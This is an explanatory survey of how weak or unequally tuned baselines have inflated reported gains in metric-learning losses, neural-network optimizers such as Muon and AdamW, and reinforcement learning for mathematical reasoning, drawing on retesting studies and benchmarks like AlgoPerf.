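Precision at 1 depends only on the nearest neighbour, so Musgrave and colleagues also used a stricter measure, MAP@R. It is average precision computed over the R nearest neighbours, where R is the number of other images in the query's class. With R = 10, MAP@R is 20% if the only correct images among the ten are at ranks 1 and 2, and 12% if they are at ranks 1 and 10. Precision at 1 is 100% in both cases. The overall result is the same with MAP@R. The contrastive loss and ArcFace tie on CUB200 at about 26.5,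 and ArcFace leads by 2.3 points on Cars196 and 3.0 on SOP.

Musgrave and colleagues call the improvement since 2006 "marginal at best". That is fair relative to the published claims, but it understates the newer losses' gains on two of the three datasets. The increase from 81.8 to 85.5 on Cars196, for example, removes a fifth of the errors.

Part of the rise in the contrastive score on CUB200, from 26.4 to 68.1, comes from changes other than better use of the loss. BN-Inception starts 10 points above GoogleNet, and the 68.1 comes from combining four models that averaged 59.7 when tested separately.

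Some papers had also offered theoretical explanations for why their loss worked better. Musgrave and colleagues point out that where the gain does not exist, the explanation must be wrong too. The same applies to the account of overfitting based on badly tuned matrix factorization.

### Miners can matter more than losses

In *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020) compared 14 losses on ResNet50 and also found them much closer together than the literature suggested. They averaged five runs of each loss and tuned the losses with small grid searches around the original values. Musgrave and colleagues object that this study did not address test-set selection, and say that their own, more thorough search greatly reduced the differences between losses. The scores do not clearly show such a reduction. On CUB200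 with 128-dimensional embeddings, Musgrave's best and worst losses are 5.4 points apart, compared with 3.5 in Roth's study excluding the weaker triplet miners, though the two studies did not cover exactly the same losses.

They also disagree about the order of the losses, as precision at 1 on Cars196 shows.

| Cars196, embeddings of 128 numbers | Musgrave and colleagues | Roth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
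| Contrastive | 69.8 | 75.8 |
| Triplet | 65.7 | 79.1 |
| Margin | 68.2 | 79.9 |
| ArcFace | 72.1 | 79.2 |

The two studies used different networks, so only the order within each column is comparable. The triplet loss is last in Musgrave and colleagues' study and level with ArcFace in Roth and colleagues', most likely because of the miner. Roth and colleagues used one that picks negative images from a wide range of distances, while Musgrave and colleagues ran these losses without one. Roth's score for the triplet loss drops from 79.1 to 70.6 when the triplets are chosen at random. This 8.5-point drop comes from the choice of triplets alone and exceeds the gap between any two rows in either column.

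Musgrave and colleagues left out most miners because recent papers were mainly about losses. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the loss formula, but it puts the margin loss at a disadvantage, because that loss was proposed together with one of the omitted miners. The margin loss's low rank in the large table is therefore weak evidence against the method as published.

Fehérvári and colleagues had judged the triplet loss more harshly a year earlier. They reran 12 methods with batches of 120 images and, for most methods, embeddings of 64 numbers. Several older methods scored much higher than their papers had reported. One that directly optimizes clusters of images rose from 58.1 to 73.3 on Cars196. But the triplet loss with the common semi-hard miner scored only 60.9, while a classification loss called proxy-softmax reached 77.0. They concluded that the triplet loss with this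 miner was the worst method and no longer worth comparing against.

This gap is bigger than in the other two studies, and part of it may come from the set-up. Proxy-softmax used 2,048 binary numbers, which take up as much memory as 64 ordinary ones but are not obviously equivalent to them. A method based on class averages also scored slightly below the triplet loss in the same study. The triplet loss does well with a different miner in Roth's study, so the advice to drop it seems to apply more to semi-hard mining than to the loss itself.

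### Whether one network and batch size is fair

Musgrave and colleagues used the same network, optimizer and network learning rate for all methods, arguing that there is no theoretical reason for a different choice to favour one loss over another. Fehérvári's results give an empirical reason to doubt this. On CUB200, the margin loss beat the triplet loss by 0.4 points with BN-Inception (51.3 to 50.9) but by 11.4 points with ResNet50 (59.6 to 48.2), so the measured gap between two losses can depend on which network a study fixes.

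Musgrave and colleagues accept that pair and triplet losses should, in theory, benefit from large batches, because a batch of 256 images contains 32,640 possible pairs and a batch of 32 only 496. They used batches of 32 to save computing time, then repeated the CUB200 experiments with batches of 256. The results were roughly the same except for FastAP, which is designed to improve the ranking of images within each batch. FastAP had been last on CUB200 but was on a par with the other methods at 256.

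*All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (Berton, Musgrave and Masone, 2025) suggests that CUB200 was a poor dataset for this check. The study ran tens of thousands of training runs with DINOv2, a newer network pretrained without labels. On CUB200 and Cars196, the choice of loss made little difference and the results were noisy. Overall, losses based on pairs and triplets improved greatly with larger batches and overtook classification losses at about 256 to 512 images per batch. On SOP, they were ahead in the experiments at 256. The classification losses' lead on SOP in 2020 may therefore hold only for small batches.

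### Results since 2020

In *Deep Relational Metric Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) followed the field's usual procedure but conceded that readers could question conclusions drawn without a validation set, and added experiments under the stricter 2020 protocol. *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* (2022) accepts that the losses perform mostly alike under equal conditions, and uses the models from the 2020 rerun to compare the image features those models rely on.

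*Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (DeMoor and Prevost, 2024) repeated the 50 rounds of search and the four-fold validation on ResNet50, adding three losses published between 2020 and 2022. On CUB200, with four models combined, these three scored between 65.9 and 67.2, compared with 66.3 for the contrastive loss and 67.1 for CosFace. On Cars196, all three scored below CosFace. The paper's own loss scored highest on CUB200, at 69.6, but not on Cars196.

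They also trained single models with 512-dimensional embeddings, reusing the settings they had found for 128 dimensions. Their own loss came first, while the multi-similarity loss fell to 61.4 on Cars196, from 89.6 with four joined models. That looks more like a mistuned baseline than a weakness of the loss, since its smaller models had averaged 79.5.

The choice of network still matters more than the choice of loss. In *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (2024), replacing a small vision transformer with a larger one raised the Cars196 score of one loss from 78.1 to 91.3. A second loss scored the same as the first on the small network and 0.9 points lower on the large one.

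Good baselines have also become easier to run. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim published a free library of losses, and Berton and colleagues found that its default loss settings were close to the best in almost all cases. Learning rates still need care, because a poor choice had "catastrophic consequences". Giving the reference vectors of a classification loss the same learning rate as the network often lowered MAP@R by more than 10%.

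Berton and colleagues also included a baseline that needs no tuning, the pretrained network with no further training. On CUB200, DINOv2 used this way did about as well as the models they trained with any of the losses. On the other three datasets, training improved the results considerably.

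## Optimizers for training neural networks: how the search space decides the ranking

Musgrave and colleagues trained every loss function with the same optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Other researchers compare the optimizers themselves, and a faster one can save a lot of money. Pretraining on general text accounted for over 95% of the training cost of the language model DeepSeek-V3, so an optimizer that needed half as many steps would nearly halve that cost. Many papers have claimed such speed-ups over AdamW, the standard choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW properly in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* and found that no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast.

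### From gradient descent to AdamW

For each parameter θ, the gradient g measures how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and moves the parameter the other way:

θ ← θ − η g,

where η is the learning rate. Momentum replaces the gradient with a running total in which older gradients count less and less:

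u ← γ u + g
θ ← θ − η u.

With γ = 0.9, a gradient's weight falls to about a third of its original value after ten steps. Gradients that keep pointing the same way add up, while those that keep changing sign cancel out.

Adam, published in 2015, also adapts the step to each parameter. It keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

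m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g
v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
θ ← θ − α m / (√v + ε).

The full rule also corrects both averages during the first steps. If one parameter's gradient is always 0.01 and another's is always 0.0001, Adam moves both by about α per step, whereas SGD would move the first a hundred times as far. The small number ε, usually 10⁻⁸, is there to prevent division by zero. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step:

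θ ← θ − α m / (√v + ε) − α λ θ.

That makes five settings, before anyone chooses the batch size or how the learning rate rises and falls during training.

### Why Adam can imitate momentum

For years, researchers left ε at its default value. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, showed that this restricts Adam more than it seems to. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is almost the same for every parameter, and Adam's step becomes

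α m / (√v + ε) ≈ (α/ε) m.

Now set β₁ = γ. The averages m and u then follow the same rule, except that m multiplies each new gradient by (1 − γ), so m = (1 − γ) u. With the learning rate α = ε η / (1 − γ), the step is

(α/ε) m = η m / (1 − γ) = η u,

which is the momentum step. The match becomes exact as ε grows without limit, provided that the learning rate also compensates for Adam's correction in the first steps. In the example above, ε = 100 would make the first parameter move a hundred times as far as the second again.

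Momentum is a special case of Adam, just as SGD is momentum with the coefficient γ set to 0. A full search over Adam's settings includes settings that behave like momentum, so with enough tuning Adam should never do worse. If Adam clearly loses to momentum in an experiment, the search was probably too narrow or too short. But the argument holds only with unlimited tuning, and the right value of Adam's ε might be too hard to find in practice. The argument also cannot rank two optimizers when neither is a special case of the other.

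### Rankings that changed with the search

Choi and colleagues repeated experiments from two earlier studies to test whether the argument matters at realistic budgets. Adam had done badly in both studies, which had tuned little besides the learning rate.

| Earlier experiment | Mainly learning rate tuned | More settings tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Image network (VGG) on CIFAR-10 | SGD and momentum beat Adam | All nearly equal |
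| Convolutional network on CIFAR-100 | Momentum beats Adam | Adam first, then momentum, then SGD |
| Text model on *War and Peace* | SGD slightly ahead of Adam and momentum | Adam first, then momentum, then SGD |

For the first row, tuning ε and the momentum setting as well was enough, with 16 trials per optimizer in the final search range. In the team's own experiments, the best ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. Optimizers still differed after wider searches. On one language-modelling task, a well-tuned Adam reached the target error in 60% of the steps that momentum needed.

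Choi and colleagues gave each optimizer its own search ranges, because settings with the same name can need very different values in different optimizers. They chose the ranges after a wider initial search and admit that the effort this took is hard to quantify. With good ranges, fewer than 20 trials were often enough. They had therefore done much of the tuning when they chose the ranges, as Rendle's team had when it needed only eight configurations on MovieLens. For this reason, Choi and colleagues define an optimizer as an update rule together with the settings left free to tune, so Adam with ε fixed at 10⁻⁸ and Adam with ε tuned are different optimizers.

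*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2021) compared many optimizers under several tuning budgets. According to Wen and colleagues, it showed that the best optimizer depends on the problem and that unequal tuning can explain most of the claimed speed-ups. Schneider and Hennig had also written one of the two studies whose rankings Choi's team reversed. Both later worked with George Dahl of Choi's team on a benchmark meant to settle how optimizers should be tuned.

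### AlgoPerf: the tuning rule as part of the entry

The benchmark, AlgoPerf, dates from 2023. An entry has to specify everything needed to run it on a new problem, including how to choose its settings. The organisers then measure how long training takes to reach a fixed validation score on fixed hardware. The first competition had eight tasks, including image classification, speech recognition, translation and the reconstruction of medical scans. Only the batch size could differ from task to task.

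Entrants could choose between two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, they submitted one set of search ranges for all tasks. The organisers drew five configurations from these ranges, ran them and counted only the fastest. They did this five times with different seeds and took the median. Under self-tuning, there was no outside search, and time spent trying out settings counted towards an entry's result, but the entry had three times as long to finish.

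*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 18 entries. Distributed Shampoo, which treats each layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers, won under external tuning. It was about 28% faster on average than the baseline, NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. Under self-tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. Both won mainly because they were reliable. Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks, and no entry reached the target on all eight.

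The organisers concede several weaknesses. Scoring took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each. Entrants know what score is achievable and roughly how long it takes, which nobody knows on a new problem. Running times depend on the code as well as the method, and before the organisers optimized their code, times in the two software frameworks could differ by up to 60%. The organisers added altered versions of the tasks to discourage overfitting, but these took a lot of computation and hardly changed the ranking.

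AlgoPerf makes the final search equal, but its rules do not count any tuning that a team does before it enters. Since the main tasks are public, a team can tune on them as much as it likes to find narrow search ranges that suit them. The first competition also did not include the kind of language model for which most new optimizers are now designed.

### Wen and colleagues: eleven optimizers with a tuned AdamW

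Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on language models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained most models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, which is about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. An earlier study had found that this ratio makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

Four of the optimizers, Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion, work on whole matrices, as Shampoo does. Muon stores a layer's momentum in a matrix M, which can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the separate patterns in M. Muon discards Σ and updates the layer with UVᵀ, which gives every pattern equal strength. For example, if M is a two-by-two matrix with 5.05 on the diagonal and 4.95 elsewhere, it combines two patterns. All four entries rise together in the first, which has strength 10, while the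 diagonal entries rise and the other two fall in the second, which has strength 0.1. If the gradients stayed like this, Adam would move all four weights equally and lose the weak pattern. Muon's update is the identity matrix, which contains both patterns equally. SOAP rotates the gradient so that such patterns line up with the axes, then runs Adam on the result.

All eleven optimizers went through the same tuning procedure. For AdamW, the search covered the learning rate, weight decay, β₁, β₂, ε, batch size, warmup length and gradient clipping threshold. For six combinations of model size and amount of data, the team changed one setting at a time, tried every value on a grid, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. For six more combinations, they searched only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. For the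 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted those values with a formula fitted to results from the smaller models.

To measure a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data and read off how much data AdamW would need to match the other optimizer. The speed-up is the ratio

data AdamW needs / data the other optimizer used.

| Optimizer | Speed-up claimed | Speed-up over tuned AdamW |
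|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3×, falling to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| SOAP | 1.4× | about 1.3×, falling to 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| MARS | 2× | under 1.2× on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | under 1.2× on average |
| Sophia | 2× | not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |

The main reason for the gap was poor settings for AdamW. Several of the earlier papers trained models of about 100 million parameters with a learning rate of 0.0006, taken from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers. In Wen's search, the best learning rate for the smallest model was 0.008. The SOAP paper was one of the few that tuned AdamW separately, and its claimed gain was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

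Other papers gave AdamW and the new optimizer the same learning rate and weight decay, even though the best values can differ between optimizers. Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Some papers also compared losses partway through training, although the ranking can change when the learning rate falls towards the end.

Tuning a baseline's learning rate may not be enough for a fair comparison. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. Three of Wen's co-authors, Hall, Ma and Liang, had helped to invent Sophia, so they were correcting their own earlier result.

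### Whether the advantage shrinks with scale

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW and no longer clearly ahead of NAdamW. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. These speed-ups are measured in training data rather than time. Matrix methods such as Muon can take up to 10% longer per step even when well implemented, so a speed-up of 1.1 times may save almost no time.

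The decline may partly be a tuning problem. Wen and colleagues took the settings for the largest models from the fitted formula, and they checked that formula with a full search only for AdamW. If the formula worked less well for Muon, Muon's advantage would appear to shrink.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest that something like this explains the conflicting results. They derived rules for how each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay should change as a network gets wider and deeper. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

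Speed-ups are this sensitive because loss falls very slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−a), where C is compute, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in compute 1/a times as large. For language models a can be as low as 0.05, so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute. Slightly poor settings for either optimizer can therefore create or hide a 1.4× speed-up.

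Evidence from much larger models also favours the matrix methods. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, about 8 billion of them active at a time, and found that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW. The difference mattered most with very large batches, which let developers spread training over more chips. AdamW got worse as batches grew, while the other two still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Khona's team transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the size of the optimizers' updates, which may not find the best rate for each. Qiu and colleagues consider such matching incorrect for Muon as networks get wider, but that error would probably hurt Muon's results rather than explain its lead.

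Several developers have adopted Muon. Wen and colleagues mention that Kimi K2 used a variant of it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other models that used Muon. This adoption suggests that Muon works at scale, but not that it is twice as fast as a tuned AdamW.

### Semenov and colleagues: a different winner

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi published another large comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), in the same month as Wen's study, and found a different winner. They tested eleven optimizers by training 2,900 models, mostly with 124 to 720 million parameters. For AdamW, they tuned the learning rate and its schedule, β₁, β₂, weight decay, gradient clipping and the initial weights. They tuned on runs of roughly the Chinchilla length, reused the settings for longer runs, and retuned for some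 of the longest.

The hyperparameter search found better settings for AdamW than several common choices. On long runs, the usual β₂ of 0.95 did worse than 0.999. Letting the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak instead of the usual 10% also lowered the loss considerably.

This study ranked the optimizers by final loss instead of speed-up. On short runs with the smallest model, many methods beat AdamW, including some that papers had claimed were twice as fast, but AdamW narrowed the gap with longer training. At 720 million parameters, SOAP beat AdamW on runs up to the Chinchilla length but did worse on longer ones. AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces the noise in the gradients, were clearly ahead of everything else.

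Two of their experiments show how training choices can decide a comparison. The original Muon applied no weight decay to its matrices and often lost to AdamW, while a version with weight decay did well at every size. At 583 million parameters, the weight decay, the final learning rate and an extra term in the loss determined whether SOAP or AdamW came first. The defaults in popular code favoured SOAP, but AdamW won with better settings.

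Wen and colleagues had found Muon well ahead of MARS. They attribute the disagreement with Semenov largely to batch size. Semenov's most thorough tuning used batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches make gradients noisier, and they argue that this favours AdEMAMix and MARS because both reduce the noise. But in Semenov's own experiments, MARS did poorly with small batches and improved as they grew. Small batches also can't explain the results at 720 million parameters, where Semenov's batches had a million tokens. For those results, Wen and colleagues point to Semenov's learning rates, which were 0.001 to 0.002 and partly carried over from smaller models. Their own search at a similar size had found 0.004 to 0.008.

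The learning rates are a plausible but preliminary explanation, and Wen's team did not test AdEMAMix. Semenov's team may have known more about tuning AdEMAMix than about tuning the other optimizers, because one of its members, Pagliardini, had led the work that introduced it. In both studies, AdamW is a much stronger baseline than earlier papers suggested, but the results do not settle which optimizer is best.

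### Muon with limited time and tuning

Even where Muon learns more from the same data, it may not be faster. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW, with 23 configurations each, on two small language models and two small image tasks. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal training time, however, AdamW was better on both language models, because Muon's updates took more than half of the training time, compared with less than a tenth for AdamW. The models had at most 34 million parameters and were trained with Muon's reference code, so the overhead should be much smaller for large models with optimized code.

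Limited tuning also hurt Muon more than AdamW. With one of the 23 configurations picked at random, Muon's average loss over training was 13.7% higher than with the best one, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With the best of five, the gaps were 1.7% for Muon and 0.4% for AdamW.

Muon is now the baseline for newer methods. *Distance-Aware Muon* (2026) compares its variants mainly with Muon with a tuned learning rate, and states that AdamW was not separately optimized. On a model with 124 million parameters, the best variant lowered the loss from 3.717 to 3.671, a small gain but over a strong baseline.

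In the latest AlgoPerf results, Muon ranks ahead of or behind a relative of AdamW depending on the tuning rule. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, ran 100 configurations of several optimizers on nine tasks, which now include a language model. They divided each task's time limit by the time an optimizer needed to reach the target, estimating that time for some unfinished runs, and averaged the results, so a higher score means faster training.

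| | One configuration for all tasks | Best configuration for each task |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon is about 30% faster than NAdamW when each task gets its own settings, but slightly slower when one configuration is used for all tasks. The official self-tuning leaderboard requires a single configuration, and Muon's best entry there scored 0.42 and came sixth of 13. The other Muon entry, written in a different software framework, scored 0.28. Most of the difference came from the best entry's better settings rather than faster code.

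Schedule-Free AdamW won again. An entry called AdEMAMix came second, but its slow average was set to phase in over 500,000 steps and no task lasted much more than 100,000, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth, although it reached the language-model target faster than the baseline. AdEMAMix can reproduce AdamW, so by Choi's argument it should not do worse than AdamW after a full search. But AdEMAMix has seven settings to tune, and the rules allowed only one configuration for nine different tasks.

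## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: understated scores for the starting model

A baseline that needs no further training can still score too low if researchers test it badly. Since early 2025, many papers have trained a language model further by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and reported how far its test scores rose above the baseline, which is the same model before that training. Researchers who re-examined these papers found that several well-known ones gave starting scores well below what the same model achieves under better test conditions.

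### The training and the tests

For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. A correct solution earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, converts the rewards into

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Training then makes solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an A of 1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58.

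Two common tests are MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME, which has 30 questions a year and is a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. Some teams start from a base model, which has mainly learned to continue text, and others start from a model that has already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one.

### How one model gets two scores

A model's score depends partly on the prompt. Chat models lose accuracy when the prompt omits the special markers that normally surround each message, while some base models do better with the question alone. A prompt that suits the trained model may therefore not suit the starting model.

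A program has to find the final answer in the model's text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which a base model ended its solution with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning, the model gave the same answer in a box, using a typesetting command common in mathematics. A program that looks only for boxes marks the first answer wrong and the second right. With such a program, the measured gain from reinforcement learning on 500 science questions was 30.6 points. The gain was 9.8 points when Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that also accepts answers stated in the text.

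The sampling temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and the best value differs between models. A solution that reaches the output length limit before stating an answer counts as wrong, which lowers the score of a starting model that rambles. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five tries 83% of the time, so giving the trained model five tries and the starting model one produces a large apparent gain even if training changed nothing.

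Finally, scores on small exams are noisy. Each question on a 30-question exam is worth 3.3 points. R1-Distill-1.5B, a popular starting model, averages 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, or between eight and nine correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Suppose a team tests this model twice and mistakenly treats the second score as a trained model's. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2 = 6.8 points. In nearly a quarter of such comparisons, the second run will score at least two questions higher, an apparent gain of at least 6.7 points. Averaging 30 runs for each score reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 1.2 points.

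### Gains under a common protocol

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much these choices affect the scores of nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Scores on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 15 points across 20 seeds. Even after averaging over seeds, varying the temperature between 0 and 1 moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes unlikely words, moved them by up to 8. Results also differed noticeably on a different computing cluster. For one model, switching evaluation programs changed the score from 22.2 to 17.7.

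They then retested published models under one protocol, using the same software, a suitable prompt, a long output limit for most models and the best temperature for each. They averaged ten runs on the small exams and three on the larger tests. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2025) later retested some of the same models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, averaging 32 runs. The models below all started from R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 28.7 in the first study.

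| Score on the 2024 AIME | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 | – |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 48.1 | 48.3 | 45.6 |

In this group, the retests mostly lowered the trained models' scores. Open-RS3's lead over the starting model almost disappeared. DeepScaleR's remaining eight-point lead on this exam was within the noise, but its gains on three of the other five tests were significant. Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, which had unusually long training, kept a lead of almost 20 points and was significantly better on all six tests. Wu and colleagues caution that some published scores were averaged over tries differently, so not all the gaps between published and retested scores reflect errors.

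Gains over base models held up better. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3 before reinforcement learning, and two models trained from it, SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero, scored 76.9 and 79.4. However, the developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 82.9, so a stronger baseline was already available. Oat-Zero's gain also varied by exam, from seven points on the 2024 AIME to only 0.1 on the 2025 AIME.

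Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most reinforcement learning methods bring only modest improvements. That fits many of the small models they tested, but their table has clear exceptions. Besides Nemotron, Open-Reasoner-Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's score on the 2025 AIME from 0 to 15.7, and Skywork-OR1 raised an already strong reasoning model's score from 39.0 to 49.7.

### Published starting scores

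In their 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores published in seven papers that had attracted wide attention online with scores from the model developers or Hochlehnert. Most of the papers had published starting scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after reinforcement learning than the starting model did when properly tested. They suspected that the low starting scores came from unsuitable prompts and temperatures, short output limits and poor answer extraction, all of which researchers can fix without training anything.

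Two of the seven papers show the size of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example. *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including random ones. The last column subtracts Hochlehnert's starting score from the published final score.

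| MATH-500 | Published start | Hochlehnert's start | Published final score | Published gain | Gain over Hochlehnert's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training problem | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| Random rewards | about 49 | 64.3 | about 70 | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Correct answers rewarded | about 49 | 64.3 | about 78 | 28.8 | about 14 |

The papers on SimpleRL-Zoo and another method, Absolute Zero, support the higher starting score for the 7B model, reporting 63.6 and 64.8. But the last column is only a rough guide, because it mixes two test procedures. A better procedure might also have raised the trained model's score, leaving the original gain intact. Checking this would require testing both models with the same procedure, so Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and every answer behind the reported scores. Their comparison shows that the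 published gains were unreliable, but not how large the true gains were.

The gain from training on one problem remains large even when measured from the higher starting score. Much of it may still come from learning how to format answers, since Lyu notes that Wang's team got most of the gain by rewarding format alone.

### Random rewards as a second baseline

Shao and colleagues tested how much the content of the reward matters by comparing rewards for correct answers with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Chandak and colleagues quote the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

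| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 28.8 |
| The model's own most frequent answer | 26.5 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.6 |
| Chance, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 16.4 |

Random rewards produced about three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but not for all models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

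These results call for a second baseline. The starting model is the right baseline for measuring whether training improved the score. But a paper that proposes a new reward usually claims that the information in the reward caused the improvement, and a comparison with the starting model cannot test that. The claim can be tested against a run with random rewards and the same problems, prompts and number of training steps, much like a placebo in a drug trial. In Shao's experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.4 points, so only about a quarter of the 28.8-point gain depended on the reward being correct. A badly tested starting model cannot inflate this difference, because the starting score isn't used to calculate it. A run that rewards only the format shows how much of a gain comes from learning to present answers properly.

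Coin-flip rewards favor no solution on average, so the updates should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of updates can change a word's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A word with probability 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but it can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. For likely words such as this one, clipping therefore blocks some decreases but no increases, so the model does more of what it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to write code as part of its solutions, which was associated with higher accuracy. The share of its solutions that included code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by Shao's co-author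 Nathan Lambert.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good actions. GRPO favoured whichever action had been more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, did not. A surprising result attributed to rewards may therefore be partly due to the algorithm.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for another explanation, that Qwen's training data included problems from the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards, while training with random rewards was unstable. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen only the first 80% of each problem, it answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems correctly and none from the 2025 AIME.

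Contamination may not be the whole explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards had effects even with training data that, by its account, Qwen had not been trained on. It attributes these effects to changes in how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) has since used the control to find abilities that a model already has but seldom uses. In its experiments with random rewards and meaningless text instead of problems, the result depended strongly on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the text.

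### Answer format and repeated tries

Lyu avoided the main weakness of the 2025 essay by scoring the same outputs twice. Across four pairs of 7B models, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics was 22.5 points with answer-extraction programs copied from public code, but 4.0 points with Lyu's own program. So 82% of the larger gain came from answer format. That share was 77% when other language models read a sample of the answers instead.

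These percentages do not apply directly to published results, because Lyu chose the prompts and used some of the programs on tests their creators had not intended them for. The effect also depends on the model and the test. On free-form mathematics, both the starting and the trained models boxed nearly all their readable answers, so format explained almost none of the gain measured by programs that look only for boxes. For a pair of 32B models, format explained about 2% of the multiple-choice gain.

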